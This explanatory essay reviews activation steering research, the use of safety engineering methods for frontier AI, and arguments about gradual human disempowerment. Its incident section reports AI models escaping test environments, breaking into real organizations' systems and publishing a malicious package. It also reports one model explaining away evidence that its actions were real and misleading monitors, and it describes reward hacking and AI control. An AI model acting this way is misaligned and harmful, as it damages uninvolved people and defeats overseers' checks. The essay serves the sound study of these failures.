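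Their other gains were smaller. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, steering reduced the OPT model's average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, while the best competing method reached 0.122. The steered text was also less fluent. For the newer LLaMA-3, the score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. The team did not compare steering with fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, because they were interested in methods that need fewer resources.

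Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a separate classifier, or *probe*, on each attention head, a component that passes information between words. The best probe told true answers from false ones 83% of the time. Probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model answered correctly, so the team concluded that the model had information it was not using.

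They then shifted the activations of the 48 most informative heads towards truthful answers. This raised the combined truthfulness and informativeness score of Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Informativeness matters because a model can be perfectly truthful by always answering "I have no comment", and strong steering pushed the model towards that answer.

Li and colleagues also compared several steering directions on LLaMA-7B, which scored 30.5% without steering. It scored 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's direction, and 42.3% with the difference between the averages. Larsen's way of calculating a direction therefore worked better for steering than Kim's. In a separate comparison with less data, steering raised the score to 43.5%, putting example questions and answers in the prompt raised it to 49.5%, and doing both raised it to 51.4%.

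Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, gave the approach a broader name and applied it to concepts including honesty, emotion, bias and power-seeking. They distinguished *reading* a concept in a model's activations from *controlling* it. To find a direction, they computed the differences in activations between paired inputs and took the first principal component of those differences, the direction along which they vary most. They often did this without labels.

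Zou and colleagues tested three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat on the hardest version of TruthfulQA. The models averaged 32% when the team took the most probable answer, and about 60% when it used a truthfulness direction to choose. The team concluded that the models often gave answers that contradicted their own concept of truth, and called this dishonesty. The results could also arise without any tendency to lie, because misconceptions are common in ordinary writing and a model trained to predict text may assign them high probability. The average rose to 47% when the team asked the models to rate how true each answer was, without using their activations.

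Zou and colleagues controlled models by adding a vector to the activations, removing a direction from them, or training small changes to the weights with a similar effect. They reported that increasing honesty in this way improved accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points.

The methods differ mainly in what they need and where they intervene:

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Main tests |
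|---|---|---|---|
| Word analogies | Word vectors | Nothing in a running model | Analogy questions |
| Attribute vectors | Pictures with and without an attribute | The generator's input | Inspecting the pictures |
| Concept activation vectors | Pictures of a concept and random pictures | Nothing; they measure sensitivity | Comparison with random concepts |
| Plug-and-play models | A classifier or a list of words | Activations, recalculated for each word | Topic, sentiment and fluency |
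| Latent steering vectors | A search for each sentence | Activations | Reproducing sentences, changing sentiment |
| Turner and colleagues | One pair of prompts | Activations at one layer | Topic, toxicity, sentiment, general knowledge |
| Li and colleagues | As few as 40 labelled examples | Selected attention heads | TruthfulQA and three other benchmarks |
| Zou and colleagues | Typically 5 to 128 examples | Activations or weights | Truthfulness, honesty and other traits |

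### What the 2023 papers credited

All three teams discussed earlier work, but none of their related-work sections covers the whole history:

| | Word analogies | Image generators | Concept activation vectors | Plug-and-play models | Latent steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

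Turner and colleagues called smile vectors the most famous example of steering a generator and credited Subramani's team for the term "steering vector", so they knew the history of the method they were extending. They described Li's team as having developed a similar technique independently. Li's team cited Turner's earlier forum post on steering GPT-2-XL, so they knew of it by the time they published, but the citation does not show that they got the idea from it.

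Zou and colleagues are harder to classify. They took their general approach from a school of cognitive neuroscience that studies patterns of activity across populations of neurons, and wrote that this view "currently has no analogue in machine learning". But their related-work section cites Mikolov, Radford and Kim, who studied concepts as patterns across many units. The language researcher Yonatan Belinkov publicly complained that the paper ignored a large body of recent work. Saphra and Wiegreffe think word analogies left "clear marks" on steering vectors.

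The 2023 work extended the older arithmetic. Larsen changed the input of a generator built to turn latent vectors into pictures, while Turner, Li and Zou changed the intermediate activations of language models not designed for this. They did so at run time, usually without retraining, and Zou's team worked with chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. All three also moved from attributes visible in a picture to traits such as honesty. A reader may not be able to tell from one answer whether steering for such a trait has worked, so a fair test matters more than it did for smiles.

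### AxBench

Linzen had shown that impressive results from vector arithmetic need to be compared with simpler baselines. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for steering. It used 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, for each of two layers in both the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

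One test was *detection*, or recognizing whether a passage contains the concept. Some test passages used a related word in a different sense. For example, a passage about a savings bank might mislead a detector for river banks. Each method's score was the probability that it rates a passage with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

The other test was steering. The model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers. Another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single 0 makes the score 0, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept scores 0. The team tried 14 strengths for each steering vector and tested the best strength on new instructions.

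| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Zou's method | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best. LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, also did much better than most steering vectors. The steering vector that came closest to these two was ReFT-r1, the team's own method, which trains one vector for both detection and steering. Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions. Prompting also improved greatly with model size, scoring about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma and 1.07 on the larger one, while ReFT-r1 did not.

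The difference between averages was more than twice as good at steering as the probe, though the two were almost equally good at detection. This agrees with Li's result for truthfulness. Word counts were nearly as good as both at detection, which suggests that many of the concepts were nearly the same thing as certain words.

The benchmark disadvantaged two of the methods. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, and acknowledged that these descriptions often miss more abstract concepts. They also paired inputs at random for Zou's method, although Zou and colleagues had found that it worked better when the two inputs in a pair differed only in the concept. Prompting works only if the model follows the prompt. That may be enough to make a chatbot mention a bridge, but a developer who suspects a model of ignoring its instructions would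 not want to rely on a prompt.

### Persona vectors and later results

Later in 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the method for character traits in *Persona Vectors*. A language model used a trait's name and description to write opposing instructions and a set of questions. For *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear, one instruction encouraged flattery and the other discouraged it. The team recorded a chat model's activations while it answered under each instruction, then took the difference between the two averages. They tested the method mainly on sycophancy, "evil" and a tendency to invent facts, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

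The team could also predict how strongly a trait would appear in an answer by measuring the model's activations along the trait's vector just before it answered. White had similarly used his smile vector to classify faces as smiling or not. Chen's team also found that fine-tuning on flawed data moved a model along these vectors, and they could use the vectors to pick out training examples likely to cause the change.

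To counter the unwanted trait, they added its vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the trait, there is less pressure during training to change the weights to produce it. This did less damage to the model's general abilities than subtracting the vector after training.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that sparse autoencoders had scored poorly on AxBench because of how their features were labeled. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions, and matched each feature with the tag it predicted best. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the features steered Gemma about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though less well than prompting.

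This shows that better labels help, but it doesn't establish a win over LoRA, because the LoRA scores came from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also did better on the new tags, perhaps because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand, so LoRA might have improved too. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to a model and expect it to be more useful for checking what a feature means than in products.

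Much of the other recent work changes either the vector or how researchers apply it. *Strengthening Target-Language Features* (2026) describes a way to improve a model's performance in a particular language. The method compares sentences with their equivalents in other languages, selects the sparse autoencoder features that differ most, and combines them into one vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) keeps the simple addition and examines which activations to build the vector from. It also lists alternatives to addition, such as rotating the activations. Barez and colleagues describe methods that follow a curved path through the activations, since some concepts may not lie along a straight line.

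A vector that works for one trait or model may fail for another. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the effects varied widely between behaviours and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Barez and colleagues warn that even successful steering shows only that a direction influences behaviour, not how, because adding one vector can affect several features at once. White could see that his smile vector had also changed the shape of a face, but someone who steers a chatbot towards honesty has to know which other changes to test for.

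## System safety engineering as frontier AI safety practice

Like AI developers, engineers who design aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have to decide in advance what might go wrong and what to test for. Their discipline, *system safety*, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and organization. Since 2023, the companies that train the most capable ("frontier") AI models have adopted practices that resemble its tools. They borrowed safety cases openly, but the origin of the other practices is less clear.

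### From broken parts to unsafe control

In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories developed *fault tree analysis* for the system that launched Minuteman missiles. The analyst starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Suppose a chemical tank can overflow only if an automatic valve fails to close and the operator also fails to respond to an alarm. The valve fails once in 1,000 fillings. The alarm fails once in 100, and the operator misses a working alarm once in 50, so the second safeguard fails about 3% of the time. Multiplying the two failure rates gives about 3 overflows in every 100,000 fillings.

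Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If the valve and the alarm both depend on one level sensor, and that sensor fails once in 1,000 fillings, the tank will overflow at least that often, which is more than 30 times the first estimate. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*.

Nuclear engineers rely on *defence in depth*, placing several barriers between a hazard and the people it could harm. A typical reactor has metal tubes around the fuel, a steel vessel around the tubes and a concrete building around the vessel. The psychologist James Reason compared such barriers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens when the holes line up. The holes can come from operators' mistakes or from what Reason called *latent conditions*, such as bad design or poor training, which may go unnoticed for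 years.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and whose steps follow each other too quickly for anyone to intervene. He doubted that adding barriers always helps, because extra safety devices can make such a system harder to understand.

Accidents can also happen when no part breaks. Investigators concluded that the Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook the jolt of its legs unfolding for contact with the ground and shut off the engines too early. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an accident model called STAMP to explain such cases. She treats safety as a control problem, in which accidents result from failing to enforce limits on the system's behavior. Following Ashby, the cyberneticist behind the good regulator theorem, she holds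 that a controller needs a goal, a way to act, feedback and a model of what it controls. The lander's software wrongly modeled the craft as already on the ground.

Leveson's method for finding such problems in advance is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes its four stages:

1. List the losses that the people involved would find unacceptable, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that would cause a loss in the worst circumstances.
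2. Map the controllers, which may be people, teams or programs, with the commands they give and the feedback they receive.
3. For each command, ask whether a hazard could arise because a controller omits it, gives it when it is harmful, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time. Each harmful case is an *unsafe control action*.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe control action.

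These methods help engineers find dangers, but somebody also has to decide whether the system is safe enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, write that the British nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965. The offshore oil industry adopted the idea after the Piper Alpha disaster of July 1988, when explosions and fire destroyed a North Sea oil platform and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that other workers had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to a regulator, and British law has required this since 1992. The operator has to show that the platform is safe, so an inspector does not have to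 find a broken rule first.

### Thresholds, commitments and reports

The evaluation organization METR introduced the idea of a *frontier safety policy* in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies. They usually set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that a model might reach, and attach to each an *if-then commitment*, which requires the company to put certain safeguards in place if a model reaches the threshold.

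OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards during development too. In August 2026 the company found that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It required its strictest security for work on Astra and paused much of that work until it could be moved to more secure environments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%.

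The table matches each practice with its nearest older counterpart. Companies also publish *risk reports*, which assess the dangers of their current models.

| AI practice | Nearest older counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Legal limits on how much of a dangerous chemical a site can hold before extra duties apply | Inspectors can weigh chlorine, but a test may not bring out everything a model can do |
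| If-then commitments | Operating limits in a reactor's licence, which require a shutdown if safety equipment is out of order for too long | The company writes its own limits and can change them |
| Isolation, monitoring and alignment training | Defence in depth | The same behaviour by a model may defeat several layers |
| Risk reports | Regular safety reviews of nuclear plants | An outside reviewer can object but cannot withdraw a licence |
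| Safety cases | Safety cases for reactors and oil platforms | A new model has no record of failures and no fixed setting |

Safety cases depend heavily on the setting. An oil platform's operator knows where the platform stands and what it does, whereas a general-purpose model may write poems for one user and run experiments for another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI suspended access until it had built new tests and monitoring.

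### A hazard analysis of the 2026 evaluation incidents

Companies test a model's hacking ability with *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model breaks into a simulated computer system to find a hidden piece of text. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations in six test runs.

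A fault tree suits the OpenAI incident, in which the models exploited a flaw in a barrier. STPA is better suited to accidents like the one in Anthropic's tests, where there was no barrier to break. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the machines online, and neither company noticed.

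The losses should include those of people outside the company. The main loss here is that an organization with no part in the test loses control of its data or systems. One hazard is that a model told to attack computers can reach real ones, and another is that nobody can stop it. Each safety constraint is the reverse of a hazard. A model in an attack exercise must not be able to reach real systems, and somebody must be able to stop the run if it does.

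The control structure has three levels. Anthropic writes the prompt and agrees the setup with Irregular, Irregular configures the network, and the model acts on the machines it can reach. Feedback should return through network logs and transcripts. The four ways in which a command can become unsafe all fit the incidents:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Omitted | The prompt sets no limits on where the model may search, and nobody stops the run when it reaches the internet |
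| Harmful when given | The prompt tells the model that it has no internet access when it does |
| Wrong time or order | The test starts before anyone has checked every route to the internet |
| Wrong duration | The run continues for hours after signs appear that the targets are real |

The last stage is to ask why. Anthropic, Irregular and the models all had the same wrong picture of the network, and the feedback that could have corrected it came late. Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the tests were over. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August, when it discovered that its first search had missed some transcripts.

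Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. Its new rules for outside testers closely match the constraints above. Testers should check the isolation before every evaluation, state in the prompt what is in scope, make sure the exercise can be solved, and use a monitor that ends a run when the model leaves the permitted area. Prompts should also express limits as instructions rather than descriptions, because "You do not have internet access" is false if the network is open, while "You should not access the internet" still applies.

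Unsafe control actions are easier to find after an accident than before one. Still, an analyst who applied the third stage to the command "start the test" would have had to ask what happens if the command comes too early, and an obvious answer is that the test could start before the network has been checked.

Capability thresholds would have helped less. The models did not need exceptional ability to do harm, and mostly used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The harm also fell far below what OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls severe, which starts at the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also cover lesser harms. Anthropic had run the models without their usual safeguards to measure their capabilities, so the safety tests themselves created the hazard. Similarly, the Chernobyl reactor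 exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which its operators had disabled some of its protections.

### When the controller discounts the evidence

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It withdrew that judgment in a later assessment, admitting that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

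The strongest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original transcript, with changes that made it clearer that the environment was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The UK AI Security Institute also reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 in its own tests, where it had deliberately given the model internet access. Closing the network would therefore have prevented Anthropic's incidents but not removed the tendency that led to them.

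Leveson's approach to accidents includes controllers with wrong models of the process they control, but designers usually expect better feedback to correct those models. Mythos 5 received feedback and explained it away. Anthropic found that some monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. This is a common-cause failure like the shared level sensor, since the same mistaken account defeats both the model's own caution and the monitor. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

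Some of the causes may be latent conditions in training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 reinforcement learning environments where cheating could earn reward. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it behaved worse than the company's ordinary models. In April 2026 Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which is the kind of hole Reason had in mind. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the incidents but does not consider them the only cause.

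The incidents also show why a model's failure rate means little unless we know the setting in which it was measured. In the first search, 6 of 141,006 runs (about 1 in 23,500) led to a break-in. In a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Engineers can usually specify the conditions of use that affect a pump's failure rate, such as pressure and temperature, but nobody yet has a similar list for a model.

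### The safety engineers' criticism

Safety engineers had complained for years that AI researchers used the word "safety" without applying the discipline of safety engineering. In November 2018, a subscriber to a system safety mailing list mentioned an AI researcher's website, which listed AI safety problems ranging from poisoned training data to the control of superintelligence. Peter Ladkin, a specialist in the safety of computer systems, objected in *AI and safety* (2018) that the list did not connect any of these problems to harm, even though safety is usually defined as the avoidance of harm. He wondered whether the researchers meant *reliability*, and said safety engineers had been pointing out this confusion for three decades.

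A system is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and the Mars lander did that and still crashed. Ladkin's criticism fits much of the peer-reviewed research. *AI Safety for Everyone* reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noise and outliers in data, a concern it compares to reliability engineering. But the list Ladkin quoted also included preventing unwanted side effects. A robot that knocks over a vase while carrying boxes may be reliable at its task, so preventing side effects is about safety in Ladkin's own sense.

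In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe examined real accidents. They accepted that the vocabulary of the 2016 paper by Amodei, Olah and colleagues captured some of what went wrong, but argued that researchers also had to study the people and organizations around a system. Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that developers should define a system's intended operating conditions, as makers of automated vehicles do. Mylius notes that she also proposed using STPA to study what emerges when parts of a system interact.

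The two fields use the word "control" differently. In STPA, it means any command or limit that one part of a system applies to another. In alignment research, as Mylius points out, "AI control" means safeguards that would prevent harm even if the AI system were trying to deceive its developers. STPA covers that kind of control and many others, so a reader who assumed the two meanings were the same would miss most of an STPA analysis.

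Defenders of a separate approach reply that AI breaks the assumptions of the older methods, because developers do not design a model's abilities part by part, new abilities appear with each generation, and a capable model may search for weaknesses in a barrier. This is a strong argument against copying fault trees, which need failure rates and independent parts, but a weaker one against STPA, because Leveson developed STAMP for software and complex organizations, where those assumptions had already failed. AI agents do make STPA harder to apply, since an agent that can write and run programs has no fixed set of commands for analysts to examine one by one, as an autopilot does. Analysts can still examine the commands that people and safeguards give to the agent.

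### Convergence since 2024

Since 2024, alignment researchers and policy specialists have taken up safety cases explicitly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for both company policy and government regulation, and noted that aviation and nuclear power already used them. Anthropic adopted the definition of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), under which a safety case must argue that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Anthropic's researchers published only sketches of possible arguments, and thought a full case could run to hundreds of pages. Ideally, it would put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe.

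In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside the company that developed it. Mylius tested STPA on their scenario. He noted that AI companies' published frameworks mention workshops, discussions and forecasting by experts, but no systematic way of finding hazards. Without one, he argued, nobody can be very confident that a safety case has not missed something. He identified several unsafe control actions for each command, including shutting the agent down too late, and concluded that STPA can find causes that less structured methods may miss. The trial covered one scenario and considered only the company's own losses, though he notes that a full analysis could add others.

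Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that justify high confidence, because it is hard to secure models well enough and deal with scheming. Mylius answers that a better list of hazards would still improve weaker risk assessments. He also cites evidence that STPA can take little staff time. At Google, two engineers spent five months part-time applying it to the reliability of an online service, and fixing the defects they found earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

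In March 2026 Feakins and colleagues, a group of two safety researchers and a legal scholar, found significant limitations in the safety cases that alignment researchers had sketched, and reworked one of them using established methods. They treated safety cases for AI as a branch of their own field, safety assurance, as the critics had asked.

Not all of the companies' commitments became stricter. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026 around regular risk reports and published plans for improving its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This differs from nuclear power, where an operator cannot change its operating limits because a competitor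 is catching up.

The reports do give outsiders something to examine. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted text. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR concluded that part of the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, objecting, among other things, to the size and wording of a survey about how people used the model. Independent assessors of safety cases do the same kind of work, and this review found a weakness, but METR could only publish its disagreement. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities.

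On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They recommend manual checks of training data and records that an agent cannot alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company describing safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledging that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI attributed the difficulty to the "emergent complexity" of each new level of capability. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models, where the question of the operating setting is hardest.

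Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on isolation alone, and it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. An internal advisory group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

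Outside authority is growing slowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's risk assessments to Californian and European law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a joint standards body, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. American nuclear operators founded a similar body in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, but they also answered to a government regulator that could close their plants. Cullen considered the regulator's independence as important as the safety case. His inquiry recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive.

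## The critique of autonomous technology as gradual disempowerment

Cullen's recommendation could work only if the new regulator stayed independent of the oil industry. In the 1970s the American political theorist Langdon Winner argued that such independence is difficult, because the organizations that run large technologies often come to control the agencies that should regulate them. He belonged to a long line of writers who feared that people could lose control of technology without any machine rebelling. AI researchers fear a similar process, which they call *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them step by step. The older writers described much of this process, but they assumed that technology would always need people.

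### Butler, Ellul and Mumford

Samuel Butler, an English writer who farmed sheep in New Zealand, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving there. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he grappled with the theory in several pieces for a Christchurch newspaper. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (June 1863), he described machines as a form of life that had started with the lever, the wedge and the pulley and was still developing. He predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, because they would always depend on people to feed and repair them and to build new ones. Even so, he ended by calling, not entirely seriously, for the destruction of every machine.

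The French sociologist Jacques Ellul published *La Technique* in 1954. He used "technique" to mean any method that people adopt for its efficiency, so the term covers advertising, office management and economic planning as well as machinery. Andrew Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, quotes Ellul's claim that technique "has become autonomous" and places him among thinkers who deny that tools are neutral.

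*Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) explains how Ellul thought this happened. People take general aims such as health or comfort for granted, so in practice they argue only about methods, which they compare by efficiency. For example, if a hospital measures two ways of scheduling its nurses, its managers will adopt the one that lets them treat more patients per hour. Ellul held that this is not a choice, since a machine could reach the same decision. He accepted that people still wanted things and that technique could advance only by satisfying social needs, but he thought it also distorted those needs.

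The American historian Lewis Mumford wrote about the "megamachine", an organization that fits large numbers of people together like mechanical parts. His earliest example was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids. He thought Western civilization had to return to a technology modelled on living things, and that this would take something like a religious conversion. Mumford discussed Butler's letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), as Joost Rekveld notes in *darwin among the machines*.

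### Winner's reverse adaptation

Winner argued that large technical systems often reverse the ordinary view of tools, in which someone decides on an end, picks a suitable tool, uses it and judges the result against that end. He called this *reverse adaptation*, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". For example, the wish to get around becomes a wish to own a car, and then a need for roads and fuel.

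Winner also used the example of American college entrance tests. The tests left out writing because a computer marked them, and people worried that pupils' writing was getting worse because schools had less reason to teach it. Campbell had described how pressure corrupts a test score. Winner was more interested in how the goal changes, because people who have adapted to a test may come to believe that it measures everything an education should provide.

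Winner's explanation was that large systems are interdependent. A car factory needs steel, electricity and customers in the right quantities at the right times, and a shortage of any of them can stop production. Its managers therefore try to control whatever the factory depends on, eventually including people's desire for cars. Winner denied that he was describing a car that "literally drives itself". He thought there was a driver, but that the driver's relationship to the car was less simple than people imagine. His central question, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy*, was whether some conditions govern an advanced technological society regardless of who holds power. He disagreed with Ellul that every large system would end up under the control of a centralized state.

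### Measurable goals, automated companies and selection

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) discusses several earlier versions of the argument from AI research. One is Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which prompted Hanson's objection about agency rents. The essay warned that the pursuit of measurable goals could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". As in Winner's example of the entrance tests, the things nobody measures are the ones that suffer.

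In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web", which he later presented in a paper with Stuart Russell. In this scenario, companies automate their management because automated companies make decisions faster. They then prefer to trade with other automated companies, because those deals close faster too. Eventually automated mines supply automated factories, which build equipment for the mines, and no company in this loop needs people as workers or customers. The companies keep growing and use up resources that people need to survive. Critch stressed that no particular company causes this outcome, because if one drops out, another takes its place.

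Critch wrote in 2024 that he personally estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection will favour AI systems over people. Selection needs only traits that vary, are passed on, and affect how widely their carriers spread. Companies will copy the AI systems that bring them the most business and drop the others, so systems that are good at gaining influence may spread even if nobody set out to build them. Butler had also applied Darwin to machines, but only as a loose analogy, whereas Hendrycks specified the selection mechanism.

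### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. But the institutions also depend on people to work, spend money, pay taxes and obey the law. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

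People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because customers earn money from their own work. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to others. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, money will stop flowing mainly to workers, and companies will have less reason to produce what workers want.

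A simple model shows how this could happen while the economy booms. Suppose output is the geometric mean of the work that goes into each task, so neglecting some tasks holds back total output. There are ten machines for every worker, and one machine does as much as one worker on any task that firms have automated.

- **No automation:** Output per worker is 1, and so is the wage.
- **Half the tasks automated:** Workers concentrate on the other half and do 2 units of each, while the machines do 20 units of theirs. Output per worker is √(2 × 20), or about 6.3. In a competitive market workers receive half of it, about 3.2.
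- **All tasks automated:** A worker is now worth the same as one more machine. Output per worker rises to 11, but the wage falls back to 1.

With a hundred machines per worker, full automation would raise output to 101 and leave the wage at 1. Kulveit and colleagues include a graph, based on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, that shows a similar pattern. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

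Culture has depended on people too. Customs and beliefs spread from person to person, so one that ruined its community would usually disappear with it. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, ideas can spread without benefiting anyone. An early and fairly harmless example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

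Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives them a reason to educate people, and it makes repression risky because soldiers may refuse to carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to a *rentier state*, which gets its revenue from oil or other resources and tends to be less responsive to its citizens. The comparison is suggestive but incomplete. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. Even the most autocratic oil states have needed human police and officials.

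Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these institutions to correct another can just move the problem. For example, if a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it and have less leverage over it. If the state also regulated AI-generated culture to protect people, it would gain power over what they read and believe. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI could spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising.

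In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable but have less and less control over what happens. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities. Both outcomes could happen without any AI system disobeying or deceiving anyone, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning each system with its designers' intentions isn't enough.

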